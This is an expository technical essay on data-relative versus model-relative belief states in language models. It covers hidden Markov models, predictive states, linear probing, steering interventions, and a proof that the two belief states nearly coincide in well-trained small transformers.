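# Model-relative and data-relative belief states in language models

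## Hidden processes, belief states and how they are looked for in a network

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the output, such as text, that an observer has seen so far. A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Since 2024, several research groups have looked for belief states inside such networks.

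A belief state is computed from a probability distribution over token sequences, and a language model involves two such distributions. One is P, the process that generated the text. The other is Q, the process the model defines through its predictions. A belief state computed from P is data-relative, and one computed from Q is model-relative. (These labels are descriptive, not established terms.) The two belief states agree if the model predicts the text as well as any predictor could. Otherwise they can differ, and it matters which one a researcher is looking for.

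### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has a set of hidden states and a set of tokens. At each step it moves from its current state to a next one, possibly the same, and emits a token on the way. One matrix per token describes these moves. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T(x) is a joint probability:

T(x)ᵢⱼ = Pr(emit token x and move to state j, given state i)

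Adding up the matrices for all tokens gives the ordinary transition matrix T, whose rows each sum to 1. The definition also needs a starting distribution over the states, written as a row vector η₀. A common choice is the stationary distribution π, which satisfies πT = π. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of matrices,

Pr(x₁ … xₜ) = η₀ T(x₁) T(x₂) ⋯ T(xₜ) **1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. The product adds up the probabilities of every path through the hidden states that could have emitted the sequence.

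The rule for updating a belief follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose an observer holds the belief η, so that ηᵢ is the probability of state i, and token x arrives. The probability that the process emitted x and now sits in state j is the sum over i of ηᵢ T(x)ᵢⱼ, which is the j-th entry of the vector ηT(x). The total of those entries is the probability of seeing x at all. Dividing the one by the other gives the new belief:

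η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

The new belief is the old belief times T(x), divided by the sum of that product's entries. The observer can throw the history away and keep only the current belief.

The Zero-One-Random process from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, which are S₀, which always emits 0; S₁, which always emits 1; and S_R, which emits either with probability 1/2. An observer who has seen nothing gives each state probability 1/3. If the first token is a 1, S₁ is twice as likely as S_R to have emitted it, so the process is now in S_R with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, S_R and S₀ are equally likely to have emitted it, so the belief becomes 1/2 on S₀ and 1/2 on S₁. After the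 history 01, the observer knows that the process is in S_R, because only S₁ can emit a 1 immediately after a 0.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief geometry of the process is the shape formed by all the points an observer can reach.

### From beliefs to predictions, and not always back

The probability that the next token is x, given the belief η, is ηT(x)**1**, the same number by which the update divides. Collecting these probabilities for all tokens gives a vector p, and Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, write it as

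p = ηM,

where row i of the emission matrix M holds the token probabilities of hidden state i. The next-token distribution is therefore a linear function of the belief. The reverse map need not exist. In the Zero-One-Random process a belief has two free numbers (three probabilities that sum to 1) while the next-token distribution over 0 and 1 has only one, so some beliefs must share a prediction. Shai and colleagues point out that three of them do. Applying the matrices once more shows where those three part ways:

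| Tokens seen | Belief over S₀, S₁, S_R | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after next is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

An observer who kept only the next-token distribution would lose nothing on the next token and would pay for it on the one after.

Other processes have no such gap. In Mess3, an HMM with three states and three tokens that is commonly used in this field, M is invertible, so beliefs and next-token distributions are linear transformations of each other. Any representation that linearly encodes one also linearly encodes the other.

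### Causal states and predictive states

A belief state depends on a choice of hidden states, which the text does not determine, because infinitely many HMMs generate the same process. Each such HMM is called a presentation of the process. In the Zero-One-Random process, for example, S₀ can be split into two states, one entered after a random 0 and the other after a random 1. Both copies then emit 0 and move to S₁. The new HMM produces the same sequences with the same probabilities, but its belief states now record the last random bit, which has no bearing on any future token and so is not needed for perfect prediction.

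Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, avoids the problem by defining states from the observable sequence alone. Two histories are equivalent if every possible future has the same probability after either one. The classes of equivalent histories are the causal states of the process. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) describes how these states could be found in stages. The first stage groups histories that give the same probabilities for the next token. The second splits these groups wherever histories give different probabilities for the next two tokens, the third does the same for the next three, and so on without end. In the example above, the histories 10 and 01 start in the same group and separate at the second stage.

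They then prove that causal states predict futures of every length as well as the complete history does. Any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must subdivide the causal states, apart from sets of histories with probability zero, so it only adds detail that doesn't improve prediction. Among all groupings that predict this well, the causal states alone need the least memory. The proof assumes that the goal is to predict the entire future. For predicting only the next L tokens, a coarser and simpler grouping would do just as well.

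Each causal state has a different distribution over all possible continuations, called its predictive state. In his notebook *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), Shalizi uses "predictive state" for both the class of histories and the distribution. He follows a construction that Crutchfield and Young published in 1989, and notes that they used "causal" loosely, because the states describe what one should expect to see and do not directly describe what would happen under an intervention. The idea arose independently in several fields. The probabilist Knight developed the prediction process, whose values are conditional probabilities of the future given the past, and machine learning researchers developed predictive state representations.

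Predictive states also update one token at a time. Suppose two histories are equivalent and the token a follows each. For any later event F, "first a, then F" is a possible future, so it has the same probability after both histories. The same is true of a alone. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of F after the extended history, so F also has the same probability in both cases, and the extended histories are equivalent.

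Under a belief η over the hidden states of an HMM, a continuation w₁ … wₙ has probability η T(w₁) ⋯ T(wₙ) **1**, so each belief determines a predictive state. Whether the converse holds depends on the presentation. It holds for the three original states of Zero-One-Random but fails when S₀ is split. Shalizi and Crutchfield define causal states mainly for infinitely long pasts, whereas a language model starts from an empty context and has to infer where in the process it is. Its task therefore includes the beliefs that occur on the way, such as those in the first two rows of the table. Riechers, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* that for neural networks he regards this updating of beliefs as more important than the causal states it eventually settles into.

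### A language model as a process

Everything so far applies to any probability distribution over sequences, and a language model defines one. Most current models are autoregressive, which means that they output a distribution for the next token given the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability multiplies these outputs together:

Q(x₁ … xₜ) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · Q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ⋯ Q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

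The result is a single distribution, Q, over whole sequences. Repeatedly drawing a token from the model's output and appending it to the context amounts to sampling text from Q. The mathematical theory of sequence prediction also treats a predictor as a distribution over sequences. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, studies when a predictor's conditional probabilities converge to those of the unknown distribution that generates the observations.

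The usual measure of the distance between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For next-token distributions p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is the average extra log-loss from predicting with q when p is true. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. By the chain rule, the divergence between P and Q over sequences of a given length is the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over contexts drawn from P. A model that matches P after every context P can produce therefore also matches P over whole sequences. Q's predictions after contexts that P never produces can be anything, because they don't affect the sum.

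Q has predictive states because defining them requires only a distribution over sequences. Q does not come with a list of hidden states, but its predictive states can always serve as one. Shai and colleagues observe that an optimal predictor has the form of an HMM regardless of what machine generated the data, if the HMM can have infinitely many states.

### Looking inside the network

Nearly all of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers that starts as the token's embedding. Each layer is made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, which read from the vector and add their results back to it, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. The vector is called the residual stream because layers add to it rather than replace it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the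 name to Elhage and colleagues (2021). In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that Balcells and colleagues examined, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. At position t, the vector depends only on the first t tokens. A belief state is a function of the same tokens, so it is reasonable to ask whether the vector contains the belief.

The standard tool for answering is the linear probe, a regression from activations to a target that the researcher picks. Shai and colleagues, who with this method found the fractal belief geometry of Mess3 in a small transformer, took the activation vector a and the belief b for each input and fitted

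b ≈ Wa + c

by choosing the matrix W and the vector c to minimise the squared error. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average belief. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the average scores 0.

The score has to come from held-out data, meaning positions not used in the fit. Balcells and colleagues fitted each probe on 1,000 token positions and evaluated it on 4,000 others. With 4,096 inputs and 1,000 examples, a linear regression can in general reproduce the training targets exactly, even if they are noise, so the fit on the training positions provides no evidence. They also shuffled the beliefs among the activations and refitted the probe, which gave an extremely low held-out R².

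A high held-out R² does not show that the network represents the belief itself. The network may represent something else from which a linear map can recover the belief. Next-token probabilities are the obvious candidate, since a network that predicts well must represent them somewhere. For Mess3, no linear probe can distinguish a network that represents the belief from one that represents only these probabilities. For processes where M has no inverse, Balcells and colleagues regressed the belief on the true next-token probabilities and tested whether the activations predicted it better. This is a sensible control, though they acknowledge that it covers only one of the alternatives.

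Nor does a probe show that the network uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Balcells and colleagues first fitted a map in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activations; call it emb. They then tried two kinds of intervention:

- Steering adds emb(target belief) − emb(current belief) to the activation, which shifts the part that tracks the belief and leaves the rest alone.
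- Patching throws the activation away and puts emb(target belief) in its place.

If the network uses the belief, putting in a target belief should move its next-token distribution towards the one the target implies, so the KL divergence between the two should fall. Putting in an arbitrary belief as a control should not produce this fall. Even a clean result needs careful interpretation, because the implied next-token distribution p is linear in the belief η. Changing the belief therefore usually changes p too, and that component of the change alone could produce the effect.

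All of these tests need a target computed before the regression. Shai and colleagues used the HMM that generated their training data, and Balcells and colleagues used the HMM that generated the prompt. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the target is the posterior of an "optimal observer" with direct access to the steered teacher model. The student network under test never had this access. These targets are all data-relative, and so is the current belief that steering subtracts, because it also comes from the known HMM.

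The activations, however, come from a network whose predictions define Q. The update rule works with matrices for either P or Q, and a probe can be fitted by least squares to the beliefs from either. A poor score might mean that the network has no belief state, or that it has one about a somewhat different process from the one the researcher had in mind. To interpret a probe for belief states, one has to know which distribution the researchers used to compute the belief.

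## Two belief states from two distributions

Suppose one HMM generates P and another generates Q. Applying the update rule along a text x₁ … xₜ, with the first HMM's starting distribution η_P and matrices T_P(x), gives the data-relative belief state:

b_P = η_P T_P(x₁) ⋯ T_P(xₜ) / (η_P T_P(x₁) ⋯ T_P(xₜ) **1**)

The model-relative belief state, b_Q, has the same formula with η_Q and T_Q(x) from the second HMM.

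Both beliefs are computed from the same text, and their labels refer to the distribution that supplies the matrices, not to the text's author. A researcher can therefore compute b_Q for text that people wrote and b_P for text sampled from the model. If P gives the text zero probability, the denominator of b_P is zero and the data-relative belief is undefined. A language model normally gives every token positive probability, so b_Q is defined after any text.

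Each definition describes what an ideal observer using that HMM would believe. Whether a network's activations represent such beliefs is a separate, empirical question. The two vectors can be compared entry by entry only if both HMMs have the same hidden states, and they may not, since P might need three states and Q fifty. For natural text, it is also unclear what P is. The example below avoids both difficulties.

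### A two-state example

Let there be two hidden states, A and B. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise, while B emits a 1 with probability 0.2. Each state is equally likely at the start. At every step the process emits a token and then moves. The true process stays in its current state with probability s = 0.9. The model behaves as if s were 0.7 and has everything else right. (The example simply stipulates the 0.7. With a real network, a researcher would have to recover it from the outputs, and then face the objection that such a target is circular.)

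Write b for the current belief in A. The probability that the next token is a 1 is

r = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b.

When the token arrives, Bayes' theorem gives q, the probability that A was the state that emitted it. This is 0.8b/r after a 1 and 0.2b/(1 − r) after a 0. Then the process moves, and the new belief in A is

b′ = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q).

| Tokens seen | True process: q | b | r | Model: q | b | r |
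|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.644 | 0.800 | 0.620 | 0.572 |
| 1, 1 | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.867 | 0.647 | 0.588 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.528 | 0.314 | 0.426 | 0.455 |

After 1, 1, 0, the data-relative belief in A is 0.547 and the model-relative belief is 0.426. Both are calculated correctly, but they favor different states because the two distributions differ in persistence. With s = 0.9, as in the data, a state lasts 10 steps on average, so the two earlier 1s still outweigh the final 0. With the model's s = 0.7, a state lasts only about 3.3 steps on average, and the final 0 outweighs the earlier 1s.

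The difference barely affects the loss. Predicting 0.455 when the true probability is 0.528 adds about 0.011 nats (units of natural logarithm) to the log-loss. A model can therefore predict the next token fairly well even if the more probable hidden state under the model differs from the one under the true process.

Psychologists have encountered this situation in people. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, an article on addiction, distinguishes the quality of a person's inference from the quality of the internal model it uses, because the model strongly affects the result.

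### Three faults with nearly the same output

In the example the model is wrong and the updating is right. Two other faults could produce almost the same prediction.

An observer can have the right model but update its belief incorrectly. For example, suppose an observer knows that s is 0.9 but remembers only the last two tokens, so it starts from an even belief each time. After 1, 1, 0, this observer uses only 1, 0 and arrives at a belief of 0.433 in A and a prediction of 0.460. Balcells and colleagues used predictors of this type, with the true matrices and a memory of k tokens, as baselines for their language models.

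The other is a faulty output. The observer has the right model and the right belief, 0.547, but announces 0.455 instead of the 0.528 that the belief implies.

Shai and colleagues split prediction into two inferences, learning the hidden structure of the process and then working out which state it is in. A predictor can fail at the first by learning the wrong structure, or at the second by updating its belief incorrectly. It can also make both inferences correctly and still fail to turn the resulting belief into the right prediction.

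Q is defined by the probabilities the predictor finally outputs, so its definition does not distinguish between these faults. For the forgetful observer, Q is a process in which the next token depends only on the previous two. From the second token on, Q has four predictive states, one for each pair of tokens, and conditioning Q on the text gives the observer's predictions exactly. Judged by outputs alone, any faulty update of one process is a correct update of some other process. If the fault is in the output, the observer's internal quantity matches b_P, but the outputs define a different process. A probe for the data-relative belief would then succeed, and a probe for the model-relative one might do worse. b_Q therefore need not match what a network represents internally.

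Experiments with coin flips show how hard the faults are to separate in practice. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of heads and tails. Across 50 wordings, every model favoured heads before it had seen any flips. As flips accumulated in the prompt, the predictions broadly followed Bayesian updating. The researchers attributed most of the remaining error to bad priors rather than bad updates, which in the terms used here means mostly a wrong model.

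One of their tests is harder to interpret. They gave the models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the rest from one with a 25% chance. Ordinary Bayesian counting, which adds each new flip to a running total of heads or tails, did not fit the models' predictions. A variant that first multiplies the old totals by a number γ below 1 fitted them almost perfectly in some cases. If the models are tracking one unchanging coin, this update is faulty because it discards good evidence. But old flips do become less informative when a coin's bias can change, as it did here. Whether the update is faulty or sensible therefore depends on which model of the coin the researcher attributes to the network, and I think the outputs cannot show which attribution is right.

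*BayesBench* (2026) reports that on coin-flip tasks, smaller models often kept their estimates too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently moved theirs towards 0 or 1 when the Bayesian reference was still far from either. A prediction stuck near 0.5 could come from a strong prior belief that coins are fair, from giving each flip too little weight, or from an output step that pulls a good estimate towards 0.5.

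Balcells and colleagues trained a readout at each layer of their language models to predict the true next-token probabilities of the HMM in the prompt. For most combinations of model and HMM, the readout's predictions were closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was. This is consistent with the network having better information than its output uses, but the comparison somewhat favors the readout, because it was fitted to the true probabilities and the network's output layer was not.

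A similar gap appears when a language model chooses actions as an agent. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 text grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated from its moves how much it valued each state. Their "belief-action gap" is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one under the decoded belief. On the 2,465 steps where every probe was correct, the average gap was 0.514 when the model had to act immediately and 0.288 when it reasoned first. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

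Some of the apparent gap could be error in the value estimates. In a task with four possible moves, the estimated values predicted only 45.2% of unseen actions after reasoning and 29.2% before it. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

Research on human judgement divides error along similar lines. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* models error as a miscalibrated likelihood, approximate inference or added randomness. *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction*, a study of the drug ketamine, fitted separate errors for sensing, inference and the choice of response, and found detectable errors only in inference. Such a result depends on a model of the separate stages, and researchers have not yet agreed on one for language models.

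### A network has no list of hidden states

A and B are part of the researcher's description. A trained network has weights and activations, but these don't include a list of hidden states over which it could have a belief. This is a reason not to treat any particular list as the network's own. We can still use the model-relative state, because it can be defined without hidden states.

The two-state model shows how. Since r = 0.2 + 0.6b, one can eliminate b from the update with s = 0.7 and write the new prediction in terms of the old one:

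after a 1: r′ = 0.70 − 0.064/r

after a 0: r′ = 0.30 + 0.064/(1 − r)

Starting from r = 0.5, the tokens 1, 1, 0 give r = 0.572, 0.588 and 0.455, the same values as in the table, but the calculation no longer refers to A or B. In this process, r alone determines the probability of every continuation, so it identifies the predictive state.

Singh, James and Rudary (2012) give the general construction in *Predictive State Representations*. It uses an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that history. They regard this table as the system itself, not as a model of it. A language model's Q determines every entry in such a table, and the row for a history is its predictive state. If the table has finite rank k, there are k columns from which every other column can be computed by a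 fixed linear formula, so a history's entries in those k columns are enough to represent its state. For the two-state model, the rank is 2, and the columns for "next token is 1" and "next token is 0" are sufficient.

An HMM factors the table, which we call D, as D = BU. Each row of B is the belief state after one history, and each row of U lists the probabilities of all continuations from one hidden state. Q determines D but not B and U. For any invertible matrix S, the product (BS)(S⁻¹U) is also D. The new factors form an HMM only if they still consist of valid probabilities that update in the right way, which rules out most choices of S but usually not all.

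The table of beliefs above also contains a second presentation of Q, another HMM with two states. Its hidden state is the one that emitted the last token, whereas b refers to the state that will emit the next. The belief in its first state is q, which is 0.314 after 1, 1, 0, while b is 0.426. Q does not single out either number as the model's real belief. The choice doesn't matter for a linear probe, because b = 0.3 + 0.4q, so a linear map that recovers either number recovers both.

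Other changes of coordinates can affect a linear probe's score. The same belief of 0.426 can be written as log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)), which is −0.30. No linear map turns log-odds into probabilities, so a linear probe for b could score below 1 on a network that stores log-odds, even though the network has all the information.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) considers a process made of several parts, each with its own hidden state. A belief about the whole process can be written in joint or factored coordinates. A joint representation gives a probability to every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions for five three-state parts. A factored representation keeps a separate belief about each part, which takes 10 dimensions. The two contain the same information when the parts are independent given the tokens. But computing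 the joint belief from the separate ones requires multiplying probabilities, which a linear probe cannot do, so the probe could score poorly on the joint belief even when the factored representation is complete.

The word "belief" also doesn't fit every compact predictive state. Singh and colleagues cite a process of rank 3 that no finite HMM can generate. Three numbers are enough to predict it, but they are not the probabilities of any finite list of hidden states. If a language model's Q were like this, it would have a compact predictive state but no equally compact belief state.

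A more general theory makes these choices explicit. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) considers a machine that changes state with each input. An interpretation of the machine consists of an assumed model of how some hidden variable produces the inputs, and a belief about that variable for each machine state. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change by Bayes' rule whenever the machine changes state. This condition does not depend on the outside world, so consistent beliefs can still be incorrect, as those of the two-state model are. One machine can have several non-equivalent interpretations, and *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) states that the choice among them belongs to the observer, not the system.

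An observer has less freedom than that in interpreting a language model, because the model outputs predictions. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that counts heads and tails, which can be interpreted as estimating an unknown bias or as deciding between two specific biases. Suppose it has counted three heads and one tail. Under the first interpretation, with a uniform prior over all biases, the next flip is heads with probability 0.667. Under the second, with biases of 0.8 and 0.2 and even prior odds, the probability is 0.765. Both interpretations fit a machine that only counts, but only the first fits if the machine also outputs 0.667 as its prediction. Fixing Q removes every interpretation that makes different predictions, leaving only the choice of presentation and coordinates.

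### Beliefs about a named variable

Researchers often want a belief about something with an everyday name, such as the topic of a document, but the predictive state does not supply one. Q assigns probabilities only to token sequences, so "the probability under Q that the topic is sport" is undefined until someone specifies a joint distribution over texts and topics whose marginal over texts is Q.

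Many joint distributions over the tokens and a named variable Z give the same token distribution Q. In the two-state model, for example, Z could be the hidden state at the start. After 1, 1, 0, the probability that Z was A is then 0.849. Z could also be a fair coin, tossed beforehand, that has no effect on the tokens. The probability of heads then stays at 0.5 whatever the text. Both joint distributions give the same Q, so no amount of sampling from the model could distinguish them.

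The best-known added assumption that can close the gap is exchangeability, which means that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. De Finetti's theorem says that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, and that predicting the next item amounts to Bayesian inference about that distribution. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) argues that although language as a whole is not exchangeable, word order matters little for topic, so a next-word predictor should approximately infer topics. Even then, the theorem gives only a distribution over words, which a person still has to label as a topic such as "sport".

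Gupta and colleagues found discounted updating, which shows how the assumption can fail. When recent flips count for more, the model's predictions depend on the order of the flips, and no belief about the bias of a fixed coin reproduces them. A researcher could still train a probe to find "the bias", but would have to take the target from the real coin or from an assumed model, because Q does not define a bias.

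One could also ask the model by adding "The topic of this text is" and reading the next-token probabilities. This uses only Q, but it measures a belief about which word follows that phrase. Linking that belief to the topic again requires an assumption, in this case that the model's answers track the topic. Okcu and colleagues questioned their agent in a similar way about its position and surroundings. Because each answer needed a separate run of the network, they analysed the answers apart from the activations and did not use them to calculate the belief-action gap.

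### Is a model-relative state true by definition?

If predictive states need only Q, a missing list of hidden states does not rule them out, but this invites the opposite objection, that every predictor has them. A program that looks up each prediction in a large table of past texts has them, and a program that always outputs the same distribution has exactly one. On this view, we learn nothing by finding a model-relative belief state in a language model.

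I think this is right as far as existence goes. Virgo and colleagues similarly conclude that every machine has at least a trivial interpretation, in which the assumed model has no parameter to learn about. They also prove that a finite machine has a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. But a deterministic machine goes to just one next state for each input, so most of its transitions are impossible. The condition therefore excludes little for a neural network.

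The definition does not guarantee how or where a network encodes the state. The encoding need not be compact. The lookup program has a separate entry for every history, which makes 2ᵗ entries for t binary tokens, while the two-state model can make the same predictions from one number. The state may also be spread across positions. At each step a transformer can use attention to go back to all earlier positions, so the residual stream at the latest position has to determine only the next-token distribution, not the whole predictive state. Shai and colleagues found a related case in a small transformer trained on a process called Random–Random–XOR. The belief geometry was missing from the final layer, and they recovered it only by combining the activations of all layers.

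A linear encoding is not guaranteed either. If the lookup program marks each history with its own dimension, fitting a linear probe on some histories does not help it predict others, so its held-out score will be poor.

Whether a model causally uses a belief state is a separate question. Okcu and colleagues could strongly redirect their agent's action by inserting written reasoning from another decision, but editing highly decodable activations gave them only limited control. Balcells and colleagues had more success with steering and patching, where target beliefs moved the output as intended and random ones did not. They leave open whether the inserted information influences predictions at later positions, apart from its effect on the current prediction.

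The two-state model can illustrate a test of that. If a network with this Q has just read 1, 1, 0 and we replace its state with the one it has after 1, 1, its prediction for the next token should rise from 0.455 to 0.588. The true process would give 0.701, but that is the wrong standard for this network. If the next token is then 1, the prediction after it should be 0.591, rather than the 0.559 expected without the replacement. A network that only sends a next-token prediction to its output, and recomputes everything else from the original text, would pass the first check but fail the second.

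## Why the two coincide in well-trained small models

The choice between b_P and b_Q matters very little in the experiment that started the search for belief states in transformers. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from a known HMM until it predicted almost as well as possible. At that point the two beliefs are nearly equal, and part of the reason can be proved.

### The 2024 experiment

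Mess3 has three hidden states, each with its own letter, A, B or C. According to the matrices in the paper's appendix, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. Since any state can emit any letter, an observer never becomes certain of the state, and the observer's possible beliefs form a fractal with infinitely many points.

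The Random–Random–XOR process (RRXOR) emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ, and repeats. It has five hidden states: one for the start of a cycle, two that record the first bit, and two that record what the third bit must be. An observer can reach only 36 beliefs, and many of them share a next-token distribution, as some beliefs do in the Zero-One-Random process.

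The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of 10 tokens. Shai and colleagues generated fresh batches of 64 sequences throughout training, which ran for 1,000,000 epochs. If an epoch was one batch, the network was trained on 64 million sequences, while Mess3 has only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible strings of ten tokens.

There were so few strings that the researchers could examine every possible input. For each one, they computed the belief by running the update rule with the known matrices, starting from the stationary distribution. They then regressed these beliefs on the activations, using the final layer for Mess3. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

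Under the Mess3 matrices, the last token accounts for about 82% of the variance in the belief after three tokens. A probe with access only to that token would therefore have an R² of 0.82 and a mean squared error of about 0.09. This makes a high R² on Mess3 less impressive than it looks, but an error of 0.0004 requires much more information than the last token provides.

Shai and colleagues ran two controls, each 1,000 times, to test whether the regression itself had produced the fractal. In one, they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and evaluated it on the other 80%, and the error was similar to that of the full fit. In the other, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but removed its relation to the inputs. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the probe at several points in training and found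 that the fractal appeared gradually. For both processes, the probe error fell as the validation loss approached its theoretical minimum.

For RRXOR, the probe succeeded only on the activations of all layers combined. Shai and colleagues expected it to fail on the last layer alone, because that layer can drop distinctions that do not affect the next token. To check that the probe had found more than next-token probabilities, they measured the distance between every pair of beliefs as represented in the network. These distances matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and those between the next-token distributions with an R² of 0.31. For Mess3, both comparisons gave a close match, as they must when M is invertible.

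The RRXOR fit deserves a little more caution than the Mess3 fit. The regression has at least 256 inputs because it joins four layers, while RRXOR can produce at most 2,046 histories of up to ten tokens. The paper's shuffling and held-out tests concern Mess3.

The theory behind the experiment is also less complete for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a single state from one token to the next, so to predict optimally it must keep everything relevant to the future in that state. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and offer it as a hypothesis that their results support. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up on how attention builds such geometry, describes the same result more strongly, as showing that transformers that minimise next-token loss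 must represent the distribution over the whole future. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief geometry linearly.

### From a known source to a shared target

The experiment cannot tell which belief the network represents, for the following reasons:

1. The researchers know P, because they wrote the HMM that generates the data.
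2. Training brings the loss close to its minimum, so Q is close to P.
3. If Q is close to P, the two give similar probabilities to what comes next after most histories, so their predictive states are close.
4. A probe therefore scores almost the same whether its target comes from P or from Q.

The link between loss and closeness in the second step is exact. The lowest possible average loss is the per-token entropy of P, and a model's excess over that minimum, e (in nats per token), equals the KL divergence of Q from P divided by the length of the text in tokens. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from this identity.

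The third step has a short proof. Draw a history h from P and consider the next L tokens. By the chain rule, the next-token divergences at the L positions add up, as they do for whole sequences. If their expected values average e, then

E KL(P(next L | h) ‖ Q(next L | h)) = Le.

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a difference between probabilities. It bounds the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

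TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

This holds for each history. Because the square root is a concave function, the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so

E TV ≤ √(Le / 2).

With e = 0.001 and L = 10, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event in the next ten tokens, averaged over histories, is at most √0.005, or about 0.07.

The same bound of 0.07 applies to the rest of a ten-token window after any number of tokens, even if the excess loss is uneven across positions. The divergences over the whole window add up to 10e and none is negative, so those over the remaining tokens add up to at most 10e.

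The bound weakens as the future gets longer. At the same e, it is 0.32 for 200 tokens and 1 for 2,000 tokens, where it rules out nothing. Braverman and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to argue that a small average loss may give little control over long generated texts, and they prove that their bound cannot be improved in the worst case. The 2024 experiment avoids this problem because its window is only ten tokens long.

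So far the proof concerns predictive states. To reach beliefs, one has to know how strongly the hidden states affect the tokens. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, study an observer who tracks the state of an HMM using slightly wrong matrices, and ask how far its belief strays from that of an observer with the right ones. In the terms used here, they compare b_Q with b_P, except that their observer also mixes a little of the uniform distribution into its belief at each step so that it cannot become wrongly certain. They define the value of observation, a number γ between 0 and 1. For any two beliefs b₁ and b₂, it guarantees that

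‖b₁M − b₂M‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b₁ − b₂‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between entries. If γ is large, two beliefs that differ a lot must also make different predictions.

For Mess3 the relation is especially simple. Each entry of bM is 0.65875 times the corresponding entry of b, plus a constant, so the distance between two predictions is always 0.65875 times the distance between the beliefs. Suppose that Q can be written with the same three states and the same M, and differs from P only in how its states persist, like the model in the two-state example. Pinsker's inequality implies that the squared Euclidean distance between two next-token distributions is at most their KL divergence. Dividing by 0.65875² gives

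E ‖b_P − b_Q‖² ≤ 2.3e.

With an excess loss of 0.0001 nats, the mean squared distance between the two targets would be at most 0.00023, less than the probe's error of 0.0004.

The fourth step follows from the triangle inequality. Scoring the best probe for b_P against b_Q instead can increase its root-mean-square error by at most the root-mean-square distance between the two targets. The same holds with the targets swapped, so their best achievable errors differ by no more than that distance.

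### Where the argument can fail

The argument depends on training that drives Q towards P. The language models that Balcells and colleagues studied had to infer the HMM from their prompt, so their training doesn't guarantee that Q closely matches P.

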